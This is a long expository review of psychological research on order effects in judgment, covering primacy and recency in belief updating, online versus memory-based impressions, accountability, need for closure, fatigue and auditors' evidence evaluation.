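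The one-card problems gave participants a number on a wheel instead of a history of cards, so they might have seemed like a different kind of task. To address this, Sarnoff gave other participants a wheel that favored Deck A with a probability of 60%, followed by three cards. The wheel replaced the first blue card of the original sequence, which would also raise a Bayesian's probability to 60%. The comparison included only those original sequences in which the participant had answered exactly 60% after the first card. Final beliefs in those sequences were still 4.3 to 9.3 points more extreme than with the wheel, depending on the order of the cards. There was no gap by the end when the original sequence had two blue cards and two orange ones, which leave a Bayesian at 50%.

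Sarnoff also compared sets of cards that support the same conclusion. For example, one blue card implies a 60% probability of Deck A, and so do two blue cards and one orange card. Participants' beliefs were 4 to 10 points higher later in the sequence, when they had seen more cards, even after Sarnoff accounted for their answers to the one-card problems. People may have judged from how often each color appeared in the whole collection. The screen made this easy by showing every earlier card, so the effect might be weaker when people have to remember the evidence.

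These findings make it risky to replace a sequence of evidence with a summary. A person who reads that the evidence so far makes A 70% likely, and then sees one more item, may end up less confident than someone who formed the same 70% belief item by item. Either person, or both, could be wrong.

### One judgment with all the evidence visible

Memory cannot explain an order effect if people can see all the evidence at once. Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz (2024), in *Time for an Update*, asked 297 people about 20 psychological hypotheses, such as whether hungry people are more cooperative than full ones. Participants first rated how likely each hypothesis was to be true, then saw the results of 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 fictitious studies, arranged along an arrow from oldest to newest. A green check meant a study had found the effect, and a red cross meant it had not. People could look for as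 long as they liked before giving their final rating on the next page.

The final rating was 1.65 percentage points higher when the last study supported the hypothesis than when it contradicted it, after accounting for the overall share of supportive studies. The belief-adjustment model predicts primacy here because the task was short and simple and ended with a single judgment. But the experiment systematically varied only the last result and did not estimate separate weights for the first and middle studies, so it could not detect whether the first study also had extra influence.

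Schreiner and colleagues note that giving the latest study more weight could be sensible, because researchers may have built on earlier work. Their participants knew the dates ran from left to right, but they also learned that all the studies were of similarly high quality. This reason for favoring the latest item doesn't apply to cards drawn at random, because a later card doesn't build on earlier ones.

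People who claimed more expertise in a topic changed their beliefs less in response to the evidence, even though they were unlikely to have real expertise in hypotheses that nobody appeared to have studied. Those with greater trust in psychological science tended to change their beliefs more. These results are about the effect of the evidence as a whole, so they do not show which people are most sensitive to its order.

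### Does an intermediate judgment change the next one?

Expressing a judgment may change later judgments. If so, raters who record a running score may reach different conclusions from those who don't.

In laboratory experiments published in 2014 and 2015, White and colleagues showed people pairs of items with opposite emotional tone, such as advertisements or celebrities' faces. People always rated the second item but only sometimes rated the first. When they had rated the first item, they rated a negative second item more negatively and a positive second item more positively. White and colleagues call this the evaluation bias. The order of the items stays the same and only the extra rating changes, so the bias is not an order effect.

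White and colleagues then found the same bias in each of four experiments that surveyed employees about their own organizations. The experiments covered 868 people from 84 organizations, with sample sizes of 240, 193, 140 and 295. The last used a Portuguese translation in Brazil. Participants were asked to think about the general state of their organization and then to judge its strategy. Each person did this twice, once rating the general state before judging the strategy, and once judging only the strategy.

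In the survey, unlike in the laboratory experiments, nobody could know in advance whether an employee would see the strategy as better or worse than the organization's general state. White and colleagues therefore sorted people by their answers. Someone who rated the strategy lower than the general state when rating both counted as having a positive item followed by a negative one.

This sorting could produce some of the effect by itself. Suppose an employee's opinion of the strategy stays the same, but their rating of it varies by chance between 5 and 7, and they rate the organization in general at 6. When the strategy rating in the two-rating condition happens to be 5, the employee goes into the positive-then-negative group. The other strategy rating will then tend to be higher, which looks like the evaluation bias. White and colleagues argue that the sorting does not determine the direction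 of the result, but that would be true only if ratings did not vary by chance.

This objection does not apply to the laboratory studies, because the researchers knew the tone of each item beforehand. It also does not apply to the legal experiment by Wojciechowski and colleagues, who had classified each part of a case as incriminating or exonerating before testing. The legal experiment is also closer to the situation the belief-adjustment model describes, since both parts concern the same suspect. In the other studies, people judged two separate things, and nothing indicated that their judgment of one should affect the other.

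Busemeyer, Kvam and Pleskac (2019) tested the effect of an intermediate judgment on a much shorter timescale in *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring*. Eleven people each completed about 1,000 trials, watching a cloud of moving dots in each one. Between 2% and 16% of the dots moved together to the left or right, and the rest moved randomly. In one condition, people rated the probability of each direction after half a second and again after one and a half seconds. In another, they gave their first rating after one and a half seconds.

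If the early rating had no effect, the ratings at one and a half seconds should have had the same distribution in both conditions, because people had seen the same amount of evidence. The difference was statistically significant only when 2% of the dots moved together. Only 3 of the 11 people showed significant effects at the lower levels of coherent motion. The design was unlikely to show a large effect, because the extra second of viewing moved the average rating only 1 to 3 points toward the correct direction.

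A firm choice may have more influence than a rating. Busemeyer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which nine people either chose left or right after half a second or pressed a button that the experimenters had specified in advance. They later rated their confidence. The choice changed the later ratings significantly in six of the nine people, making them less extreme. White's extra ratings had the opposite effect, but White's second item always contrasted with the first, whereas the dots kept moving in the same direction. (White and colleagues derived their prediction of the evaluation bias from a quantum probability model, in which a judgment changes the state of belief, and a model of the same kind predicts that the choice will affect later ratings.)

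Rather than always increasing recency, frequent judgments can also commit people to an early conclusion. Wojciechowski and colleagues describe an experiment by Yearsley and Pothos (2016) in which people evaluated evidence about a hypothetical crime. The more often they had to judge whether the suspect was guilty, the less likely they were to abandon their initial belief. In a study by Carlson and Russo (2001), people who had formed a tentative verdict interpreted new evidence in its favor.

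### Response mode and series length

Experiments with trait words, numbers, cards and criminal cases give fairly broad support to the prediction of recency when people judge at each step. The clearest failures concern the model's explanation of that recency. Tubbs and colleagues found recency with consistent evidence, and most of Sarnoff's participants showed no order effect even with mixed evidence. Support for the prediction of primacy when people judge at the end depends more on the material. Primacy appears with lists of trait words and numbers, but a dominant episode can override it, and in Schreiner and colleagues' simple display the latest study had slightly more influence.

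These experiments barely test the separate prediction about long series. Hogarth and Einhorn count a series as long if it has at least 17 items, but Mink and Briggs used two descriptions per character, Sarnoff used four cards, and Schreiner and colleagues stopped at 12 studies.

Sarnoff's data do allow a small check on the assumption behind the prediction, that people become less sensitive as evidence accumulates. If they do, the model predicts that a contrary card's extra effect when it comes last, rather than earlier, should shrink as the number of cards grows. In the version with 60% decks, putting the contrary card last lowered belief by an extra 8.2 points after two cards, 9 points after three and about 10 points after four. The effect therefore did not shrink over four cards, although sensitivity could still begin to decline later.

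A direct test would use series shorter and longer than the 17-item boundary, each presented in two orders and with both response modes. It would also need to estimate the weight given to the item at each position. Otherwise, a strong influence of the first few items could be mistaken for a steady decline in sensitivity across the whole series.

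## Impressions formed during a series and impressions rebuilt from memory

Suppose a colleague asks a manager, after a long job interview, whether to hire the candidate. The manager may have formed an opinion during the interview and only need to report it. Otherwise, the manager has to think back over what the candidate said and form an opinion then. In *The Relationship between Memory and Judgment*, Hastie and Park (1986) called an opinion that is updated as the evidence arrives an online judgment. They used the term memory-based judgment for an opinion constructed afterwards from what the person can recall.

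An online judgment still reflects items the person has since forgotten. If a candidate gives three answers worth 8 points each and then three worth 2, a manager who keeps an accurate running average ends at 5. A manager who keeps no running average and later remembers only one good answer and two bad ones would average those to get 4.

A memory-based judgment is therefore subject to the biases of recall. If people average the items they can remember, each item's position weight is roughly its chance of being recalled divided by the sum of all the items' chances. The table uses invented figures for a series of four. Right after the series, people recall the first and last items best, which is the usual serial-position effect. A delay then removes the last item's advantage.

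| Item | Chance of recall right away | Position weight | Chance of recall after a delay | Position weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.22 |

The second half of the series has slightly more weight right after the series ends (weak recency), but the first half has clearly more after the delay (primacy). The delay should not cause this shift in an online judgment, because its position weights depend on how the person updated during the series.

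### Does recall predict judgment?

Hastie and Park reviewed studies of impressions, attitudes, legal blame and probability estimates. They found that strong links between memory and judgment were rare and that results often conflicted, although people who remember many good things about someone might be expected to judge that person favorably. They argued that the link should appear in memory-based tasks and usually be absent in online ones.

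The standard test is to ask people for a judgment, have them recall the items, and check whether those who recalled more favorable items also judged more favorably. We would expect a positive correlation if people built their judgments from memory, but it can also arise when an online judgment influences memory. A manager who already likes a candidate may have paid more attention to the good answers, or may search memory for them later. The correlation can be negative if people instead pay special attention to items that contradict their impression.

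A correlation near zero between recall and judgment is ambiguous too. Moser (1992) pointed out in *Does Memory Affect Judgment* that most evidence for online judgment came from tests of how well people recalled the original items, which may not be what they had in mind when judging. In a direct comparison, a measure based on material that people generated themselves showed a link between memory and judgment that ordinary recall did not.

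Small samples also make it hard to tell whether studies disagree. In *The closed-mindedness that wasn't*, people who recalled relatively more of a man's intelligent behaviors rated him as more intelligent, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.31 in two groups of about 50. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* reports a correlation of only 0.15 between how far repeated information swayed people and how much better they recalled it. But with 95 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.34, so the true correlation could be as strong as those in the other experiment.

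### When recall and impressions come apart

Comparing order effects in recall and in impressions avoids some of these problems. In 1963 Anderson and Hubert found that people recalled the late words in a list of trait words best, but the early words had more influence on their impressions. If people built their impressions from the words they recalled, the words they remembered best should have had the most influence. Anderson concluded that people store an impression separately from the words that produced it, an idea later called the two-memory hypothesis. However, asking for recall complicates this comparison because it can change the impression, as in the earlier experiments where it replaced primacy with recency.

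In *The independence of evaluative and item information*, Dreben, Fiske and Hastie (1979) divided 80 undergraduates into five groups and gave them four pieces of information about each of several people. Three groups rated the person after every item and recalled all four items at the end. One of these groups worked without interruption, one rated traits between items, and one did math problems between items. The other two groups rated the person only once, after the fourth item, and only one of them then had to recall the items.

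In the three groups that rated at every step, the latest item had the most influence on each rating. The two groups that rated once showed slight primacy, whether or not they took the recall test. Every group that took the test showed the same U-shaped recall pattern, remembering the first and last items best. Changing the response mode reversed the order effect in impressions but left recall almost unchanged, which is hard to explain if the impressions came from recall.

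Dreben and colleagues also found low, nonsignificant correlations between how well people recalled items and how much weight those items had. This is weaker evidence, because each group would have had only 16 students if the groups were equal. The filler tasks spread the items out, but the experiment did not vary the delay between the last item and the final rating.

Apao did vary that delay in a doctoral dissertation, *Affect and Memory*, and got a different result. Eighty people heard two lists of 12 trait words, rated how likable the person was, and recalled the words. Reading the words slowly strengthened primacy in impressions and, for the second list, in recall. Waiting 25 seconds weakened recency in recall and, among men only, in impressions. By the second list, everyone knew a recall test was coming, which may have led them to concentrate on individual words. In an earlier experiment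 with nonsense words, in which one group rated and another recalled, the delay reduced recency in recall but did not affect ratings.

Amnesia separates impressions from memory more sharply. *The Role of Forgetting in Undermining Good Intentions* describes a study by Johnson, Kim and Risse of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that severely impairs new memories. The patients saw two faces, one paired with a story of good deeds and the other with a story of bad ones. Between two hours and twenty days later, the patients remembered little of the stories but still tended to prefer the good person.

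Numbers allow a more exact test because researchers can compute the judgment a person would make from only the items they recalled. In *The role of episodic memory sampling in evaluation*, Mason, Brown and colleagues (2023) showed people sequences of seven two-digit numbers. After each sequence, people recalled as many numbers as they could in 15 seconds and bid for another draw from the same source, in varying order. Among the 33 people who completed every trial, the average of all the numbers shown predicted bids far better than the average of the numbers recalled.

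The recalled numbers predicted bids better than the full set did only when people recalled them before bidding. Recalling the numbers may have given them extra influence, as a second presentation would. When Mason and colleagues analyzed individuals, 4 people appeared to rely mainly on recall and 6 on the full set of numbers. For the other 23, both helped predict the bids. Most people therefore seem to combine an impression formed during the series with one rebuilt from memory, which group averages don't show.

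### Causal judgments over 24 days

Most of these experiments last minutes, so people can keep much of the evidence in mind. Rottman and Zhang (2025), in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, compared such short sessions with learning spread over weeks. They analyzed data from 186 people who used their phones to learn whether a fictitious medicine worsened a symptom, such as arthritis pain. Everyone did the task twice, once with 24 events about 15 seconds apart and once with one event a day for 24 days.

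Each event showed a scene, such as a gym or a flower shop, and whether the person had taken the medicine that day. Participants predicted whether the symptom would occur and then learned whether it had. The medicine made no difference in one half of the events and raised the probability of the symptom by 67 percentage points in the other. The half in which the medicine had an effect came first for 96 people and last for 90. At the end, participants judged the medicine in five ways, including how strongly it affected the symptom on average over all 24 days and whether they should keep taking it. They also saw the scenes again and tried to recall what had happened in each.

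| | 24 events in a row | One event a day |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgments | No significant order effect on any of the five measures | Recency on four of the five |
| Memory for what happened in each event | First event remembered better than the middle ones; no significant advantage for the last | No significant advantage for the first or last |

Order affected judgments and memory differently. In the short version, memory was better for the first event, but judgments favored neither half. In the long version, the first event lost its advantage in memory, while judgments showed modest recency, of 0.33 to 0.52 standard deviations on the four measures. None of the direct comparisons between the short and long versions was significant in the main analysis, so the evidence for recency over 24 days is stronger than the evidence that spacing out the events caused it.

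Rottman and Zhang also used each person's memories to calculate how much the medicine's effect had differed between the two halves. Perfect memory would have given a difference of 0.67. The difference calculated from people's memories averaged 0.17 in the short version and 0.04 in the long one, and the 0.04 was not distinguishable from zero. Yet when asked directly, people in both versions could tell that the medicine's effect had changed, and in which direction.

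This is good evidence that the judgments did not come mainly from memories of particular days, but it does not rule out memory altogether. People may have remembered some events without connecting them to the scenes, and the recall test would have missed those memories. Predicting the symptom at every event may also have encouraged online updating, although people made these predictions in both versions.

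### What decides the route

The most obvious influence is whether people expect the question. If it comes as a surprise, they may have no running impression to report, so Hastie and Park regarded surprise questions as a typical case of memory-based judgment. Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, varied what 135 people expected to do with sequences of numbers. Some knew they would only have to recall the numbers, some knew they would only have to bid, and the rest found out which task they had to do after each sequence. People who expected only recall remembered 61% of the numbers, compared with 50% for those who might have to do either.

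The likely reason is that people who might have to bid were working out a running value, which somewhat impaired their memory. They earned an average of 39.9 credits, but simulations suggested that they could have earned 49.0 by concentrating on memorizing the numbers and bidding from what they recalled. Some people may prefer to judge online even when it earns them less. But people who expect a question do not always judge online. Mason and colleagues also cite experiments by Aldrovandi and others in which people relied on memory despite knowing they would have to evaluate.

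People can judge online and still remember the evidence very well. Hamilton, Katz and Leirer, in *Cognitive Representation of Personality Impressions*, found in three experiments that people trying to form an impression of someone recalled more of that person's behaviors than people trying to memorize them. Behaviors can fit together into a picture of a person, which may make them easier to remember, whereas seven unrelated numbers are hard to organize.

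The effect of mental load is less clear. Hoffmann and Hosch (2023), in *Predicting serial position effects and judgment errors in retrospective evaluations from memory recall*, found that recall was linked to evaluation, but not for shorter sequences, perhaps because people tried to average those. This suggests that people fall back on memory when a series becomes too long to average. But in earlier research on causal learning that Rottman and Zhang review, increasing mental load increased recency. The proposed explanation is that people under load can no longer hold on to an early hypothesis, so they adjust their estimate after each event, which would still be a form of online judgment, though a cruder one.

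People may judge from memory if their running impression fades during a delay before the question. In a second experiment with 262 people, Mason and colleagues found that bids were less accurate when people had to both recall and bid after every sequence. They suggest that people lost the running average they held in mind during the recall task. They also describe work by Montgomery and Unnava in which a delay after a series of vacation events or music clips shifted both recall and evaluations from recency toward primacy, as expected if people judge from memory. Miller and Campbell's lawsuit experiment also showed primacy after a delay, but retention did not account for the changes of opinion.

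### How the routes relate to the belief-adjustment model

The model's step-by-step process is a form of online judgment, since the anchor keeps the influence of items the person has forgotten. The model's other process, a single adjustment at the end, differs from memory-based judgment. Hogarth and Einhorn's equation for this process combines all the items and has no term for forgetting. It applies equally well when the evidence is still on the screen and nobody needs to recall it. In the version where the first item supplies the anchor, part of the judgment also forms at the start.

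Response mode is a separate matter again, since someone who expects a question can update after every item and still answer once.

| Situation | Process in the model | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment after every item | Step by step | Online |
| One expected judgment, complex material | Step by step | Online |
| One expected judgment, short and simple series | Single adjustment at the end | Online, memory-based or a mixture |
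| One unexpected judgment | No separate prediction | Mostly memory-based |

The ambiguity matters most in the third row. Dreben and colleagues found slight primacy with a single rating, which fits the model's single adjustment and an online impression formed with declining attention equally well.

Online judgment does not have to produce recency. In the 2023 experiment by Mason and colleagues, an equal-weighted average of all the numbers predicted bids better than a running estimate that moved a constant fraction of the way toward each new number. People can weight the numbers equally online if their adjustments shrink at the right rate.

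The 24-day experiment raises a deeper problem for the model, because a single running belief contains no record of how it was formed. A belief that the medicine is moderately harmful could result from a constant moderate effect or from a strong effect that disappeared, yet participants could tell that the effect had changed. They may have kept separate impressions of the early and recent periods and combined them when asked for one overall judgment. Recency is unlikely to have come from misreading the question as one about recent days, because it was numerically largest when the question explicitly asked about all 24 days.

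## Accountability, need for closure and fatigue as influences on primacy

Psychologists have two main explanations for primacy in impressions of people. Anderson proposed that attention fades over a list of traits (attention decrement), while Asch proposed that people interpret later traits to fit the earlier ones (changed meaning).

Someone whose attention has faded needs a reason to concentrate again, but concentrating throughout may not prevent bias in someone who interprets everything in light of a first impression.

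### Less attention or a changed meaning

The final judgment alone cannot show which explanation is right. Suppose a manager averages two pieces of information about a job candidate, rated 8 and 2 on a ten-point scale. If the items have equal weights and fixed meanings, the judgment is 5 in either order. If attention fades, so that the first item has a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4, the judgment is 5.6 with the good item first and 4.4 with the bad item first.

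Now suppose the manager weights both items equally but sees the second as a fifth of the way closer to the first than it is. After the good item, the bad one seems worth 3.2 instead of 2, and the average is again 5.6. After the bad item, the good one seems worth 6.8, and the average is again 4.4. In general, moving the second item a fraction m of the way toward the first has the same effect as lowering its weight from 1/2 to (1 − m)/2.

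Researchers can separate the explanations by controlling attention or by asking people how they interpret each item. Anderson and Hubert controlled attention with a recall test, which removed primacy, as the attention explanation predicts. *Order effects in assessments of sporting ability* (Smith, 2009) describes a 1965 experiment in which a word's influence fell linearly with its position in the list, as it would if attention declined steadily. The primacy that Hendrick and Costantini found with numbers also fits the attention explanation, because 150 means the same thing whatever number came before it.

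These results do not rule out the possibility that early words in a description of a person change the meaning of later ones. Someone expecting a recall test may treat the words as a list to memorize instead of a description of one person, which would also weaken the influence of early words on later ones. Anderson and Jacobson suggested in 1965 that people may instead notice a later trait that contradicts the earlier ones and dismiss it as unreliable, which would lower its weight without any loss of attention.

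The most direct evidence for changed meaning comes from consumer decisions. In three experiments reported in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* (Bond, Carlson and colleagues, 2006), people rated individual pieces of information about something they were evaluating, such as a product they might buy. People with a favorable first impression rated the later information more favorably. Simple inattention cannot explain this, because they were rating the later information itself. But their ratings may partly have reflected how much they liked the product overall, rather than how they understood each feature.

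Bond and colleagues also describe an experiment by Carlson, Meloy and Russo on choices between two brands. The researchers ordered the information so that one brand took an early lead, and roughly 70% of participants chose it. The researchers traced this primacy effect to biased ratings of the later information.

Interruptions weaken primacy, but this does not clearly support either explanation. In 1957 Luchins gave people two paragraphs about the same person, one describing friendly behavior and the other shy behavior. The first paragraph influenced impressions more, but doing arithmetic between the two weakened this effect. Luchins thought the break kept people from reading the paragraphs as a continuous whole and drew more attention to the second one.

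Smith tested the idea again with 150 ultimate frisbee players, who watched eight video clips of another player. Half saw the successful clips first, and half saw the unsuccessful ones first. One group watched without a break, one had an empty 60-second pause after four clips, and one spent that pause planning a defensive strategy.

| What happened after four clips | Advantage in rated ability when the successful clips came first |
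|---|---|
| No break | 0.72 points |
| Empty pause | 0.04 points |
| Planning task | −1.20 points |

Participants rated players on a ten-point scale, and the comparison adjusts for each participant's rating of a second player. Primacy disappeared with the empty pause and turned into recency with the planning task. If the break worked only by letting people rest, it is unclear why a demanding task had a larger effect than doing nothing. The task may have reduced the influence of the first impression or made the first clips harder to remember.

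There is therefore good evidence that fading attention causes primacy in word lists and that biased interpretation causes it in product evaluations. The two can also operate together, since a person who has already reached a conclusion has less reason to look closely at later evidence.

### Accountability before and after the evidence

In 1983, Philip Tetlock tested whether people would hold on to first impressions less if they had to justify their judgments to someone else. Participants read evidence from a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Some read the incriminating evidence first, and others the exonerating evidence. One group learned before reading that they would have to justify their judgment, another learned this only after reading, and a third did not expect to justify it.

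Primacy appeared among participants who learned only after reading the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments, and among those who did not have to justify them at all. Participants who knew before reading that they would have to do so showed no primacy and remembered the evidence better.

Accountability seems to have changed how people took in the evidence, since late notice was less effective than early notice. If accountability had only made people more careful about the answer they gave, the timing should not have mattered. Those who learned late had already neglected some of the later evidence or interpreted it to fit their first impression, and knowing that they had to defend their answer could not undo that. The result is compatible with both explanations of primacy, because accountable people may both pay more attention to the later evidence and be more willing to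 revise their impression.

In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. The form that does is "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience", in which people expect to answer to someone they respect, do not know that person's views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. People who know the audience's views can adopt them, and people who have already taken a position may look for arguments in its favor.

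The last condition is a possible drawback of step-by-step responding, because each stated judgment gives people another position to defend.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis draws on that review to argue that any attempt to improve analysts' judgment through accountability first needs carefully controlled field trials.

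Smith tried to remove primacy in 100 frisbee players by making half of them accountable for their ratings. These players took the role of a selector for a club, wrote a paragraph supporting their ratings and expected the player in the clips to receive it as feedback. Primacy appeared with and without these instructions. However, the players who received them did not report making more effort than the others, so the instructions had probably not made them feel more accountable. They knew they would never have to defend their ratings in person.

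Smith then divided the players by how much effort they reported. Primacy appeared in both halves, which is a more serious problem for the idea that people can avoid it by trying harder. But self-reported effort is a rough measure, and the experiment was small for this kind of question, with about 25 people in each combination of order and accountability. Even if accountability removed a primacy effect completely, detecting the difference between accountable and unaccountable people would take about four times as many participants as detecting the primacy effect itself, because the comparison uses four group averages instead of two and each group contains a smaller share of the sample.

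### Need for closure

Arie Kruglanski and colleagues explained the effect of accountability as part of a broader theory of motivation. Its central concept is the need for closure, which *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996), by Kruglanski and Webster, defines as a desire for definite knowledge on some issue. Someone with a high need for closure wants an answer, whatever it turns out to be. The need varies between people, but circumstances can also raise or lower it.

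The need for closure leads people to "seize" on early information to reach a conclusion quickly, then "freeze" on that conclusion and resist changing it. Both tendencies should increase primacy. Time pressure and fatigue raise the need for closure because they make further thinking harder, while accountability lowers it because a hasty mistake would have worse consequences.

The theory predicts when primacy will be strong but does not specify how it arises. A person who has frozen on an impression could ignore later items or interpret them to fit that impression.

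Kruglanski and Freund (1983) reported the first test in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, using three experiments with a total of 200 high school students and 144 female teacher trainees. They expected people to stick to early conclusions more under time pressure and less when they feared that others would find their judgment wrong. According to Kruglanski's *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness* (2004), primacy in the experiment on impressions increased with time pressure and decreased when participants expected to be evaluated.

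Another of the experiments found the same pattern in a task that did not involve first impressions of people. Participants compared the probabilities of simple and compound events. If seven independent steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is only 48%. People tend to start from the probability of a single step and adjust it too little. Time pressure increased such errors, and accountability reduced them.

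This suggests a connection with the belief-adjustment model, which also attributes primacy in a single final judgment to adjusting too little. For example, if time pressure lowered the adjustment weight from 0.8 to 0.5, the first item's share of the judgment would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. The model could therefore account for the effect of time pressure without a new mechanism.

Time pressure could also increase primacy by leaving people too little time to absorb the later items, so it is important to vary the need for closure in other ways. In *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* (1985), Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen reported three further experiments. Their methods included asking for a global impression instead of a detailed one, to raise the need for closure, and emphasizing how a mistaken judgment would harm the person being judged, to lower it. They reported that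 the results strongly confirmed the predictions in all three.

### Mental fatigue

Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996), in *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, tested the effect of fatigue on primacy in psychology students who played a personnel manager deciding whether to hire someone. The researchers randomly assigned students to do the task before or after an ordinary class, or after a long final exam. Students who had just taken the exam reported more fatigue and showed much stronger primacy. The difference in primacy disappeared when students expected to account for their impressions.

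The experiment also measured how much information students wanted. Before evaluating the candidate, they chose which documents to read from a list that included a résumé, references and transcripts. Fatigued students asked for fewer pages, and accountable students asked for more. *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness* interprets both results through the need for closure, since people who want an answer quickly should be satisfied with less evidence.

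The effect of accountability suggests that fatigued students could still use the later information when they had a reason to make the effort. But taking a final examination differs from attending a class in ways other than fatigue. Students who have just finished an examination may be relieved, anxious about their results or eager to leave, and any of these could make them less willing to work through the evidence.

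### How well the need for closure is supported

*The Psychology of Closed Mindedness* cites support for the theory from experiments on time pressure, global impressions and fatigue, and from a study in which people who scored higher on a questionnaire, the Need for Closure Scale, showed stronger primacy. Kruglanski coauthored all of these studies, so they are not very independent replications. The finding that accountability reduces primacy is more secure because Tetlock obtained it separately.

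Steven Neuberg and colleagues argued in the 1990s that the need for closure questionnaire combines different motives instead of measuring a single one. Roets (2007) discusses the dispute in a doctoral thesis and examines how the parts of the scale relate to seizing and freezing. Experiments that directly change people's need for closure avoid this problem, but each may also change something else.

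In one of Smith's experiments, however, when frisbee players judged once at the end, only those with a high motivation to think showed primacy. An explanation based on need for closure would suggest weaker primacy in this group, because people who enjoy thinking should be in less of a hurry to settle on an answer. Motivation to think is not the exact opposite of need for closure, but the result casts doubt on the idea that primacy is always a sign of too little thought. People who think hard about the first few items may form a more definite impression and use it to interpret the later ones.

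The effect of wanting a particular conclusion could depend on the order of the evidence. In *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness*, Kruglanski predicts that someone hoping for good news should show strong primacy when the good news comes first, because that person can stop at the welcome conclusion. Primacy should be weaker when the bad news comes first, because the person has a reason to keep looking. The book gives no specific evidence for this prediction.

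### Confidence and the contrast effect

A high need for closure can also make people more confident. Time pressure, background noise and dull tasks have all increased confidence in experiments. Kruglanski argues that this happens because people who consider fewer alternatives see less reason to doubt their answer. Confidence itself may also affect how people respond to later evidence.

Morton (1993), in *Order effects in auditors' internal control judgments*, proposed that people's confidence in their belief determines whether they show primacy or recency. People with little confidence should show the contrast effect, and therefore recency, while those with more confidence should hold on to the belief, which produces primacy. Morton formalized this by adding confidence to the belief-adjustment model.

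In the original model, contrary evidence reduces a strong belief more than a weak one. But the strength of a belief can differ from a person's confidence in it. Someone might think a claim is 70% likely after one vague report or after a hundred careful measurements, and would probably defend the belief more firmly in the second case.

One simple way to express the idea is to reduce the weight of any item that contradicts the current belief. This equation is an illustration, not Morton's own. For a negative item that contradicts a favorable belief, it is:

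wₖ = (1 − cₖ₋₁)αSₖ₋₁

Here cₖ₋₁ is the person's confidence before the latest item, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). For a positive item that contradicts an unfavorable belief, the weight is (1 − cₖ₋₁)β(1 − Sₖ₋₁). The table applies this to one positive and one negative item, each of strength 0.4. The starting belief is 0.5, and the first item has its full effect.

| Confidence after the first item | Final belief, positive item first | Final belief, negative item first | Order effect |
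|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.58 | Recency |
| 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.44 | Primacy |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.36 | Strong primacy |

For two items of equal strength a, recency gives way to primacy when confidence reaches a/(1 + a), so reversing recency again takes less confidence when the evidence is weak. Unlike the model's assumption of declining sensitivity, this version can produce primacy after very few items if the person becomes confident early.

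Morton tested the proposal with 50 auditing students and 85 experienced auditors. They read about a hypothetical company's internal controls and judged how likely the controls were to prevent or detect major errors in its accounts. Half the information described strengths and half described weaknesses. Some participants read the strengths first and others read the weaknesses first, in either a short or a long series. Morton used each group's reported confidence to predict how the order effects would differ between groups.

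The predictions held for the students but not for the experienced auditors. The order effects that the auditors did show were recency effects, which suggests that experience may make people less likely to cling to an early belief.

Even the students' results are weak evidence that confidence was the cause. Morton varied confidence through experience and the amount of information, so students with a long series also had more items to read. The original model already predicts that long series push people toward primacy, regardless of confidence. A stronger test would give everyone the same evidence and change only their confidence, for example by varying how reliable they think the first few items are. Confidence is a plausible influence on the direction of order effects, but it has much less support than accountability.

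### From short descriptions to hours of viewing

Most of these experiments used short written or spoken descriptions, and Smith's videos consisted of only eight clips of one player performing a simple drill. The results may not extend to people who watch someone's behavior for hours, and primacy itself may be weaker in that setting. In *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception*, 1,395 people watched videos of actual behavior in ten situations, and their overall impressions were closer to their later judgments than to their early ones.

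Another difference is that Webster and colleagues' students were already tired when they began the task, whereas people who watch for hours usually start fresh and tire along the way. Fatigue that builds during a long series could push judgments in either direction. People might form a careful impression early and neglect what comes later, which would increase primacy. Or they might lose track of the early events and rely on what they have just seen, which would increase recency, as mental load has done in causal learning.

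## Order effects among auditors, physicians and other professionals

Most of the experiments described so far used students or online volunteers. Professionals have training and experience, and many must defend their conclusions, so they might be less prone to order effects. Researchers have tested this most often with auditors, who check whether a company's accounts contain serious errors.

Audit work closely resembles the process in the belief-adjustment model. Krishnamoorthy, Mock and Washington (1999) write in *A comparative evaluation of belief revision models in auditing* that auditors usually gather evidence in sequence and revise their estimate of the risk of error as they go. A reviewer may later read all the evidence together, so audit work includes situations similar to both step-by-step and end-of-sequence responding. Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016) add in *Professional Skepticism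 and Auditor Judgment* that auditing standards generally do not specify the order in which auditors should process evidence. Researchers can therefore vary the order without making the task unrealistic, and a firm could change its usual order if that order caused errors.

### Mixed and consistent evidence in audits

In *Sequential belief revision in auditing*, Ashton and Ashton (1988) ran five experiments with simplified audit problems. Auditors' beliefs depended on the order of the evidence and on how the researchers presented it. They also changed their beliefs more in response to evidence against their current view than to evidence for it. The belief-adjustment model's contrast effect would produce the same asymmetry in someone who already leans toward a conclusion.

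Tubbs, Messier and Knechel repeated the test with more realistic audit scenarios in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, using 251 experienced auditors in four experiments. In one experiment all the evidence was positive, and in another it was all negative. Order made no significant difference in either, as the model predicts. The other two experiments mixed positive and negative evidence, in sets of two or four pieces. Auditors showed recency in both when they responded after every piece, but in only one when they responded once at the end.

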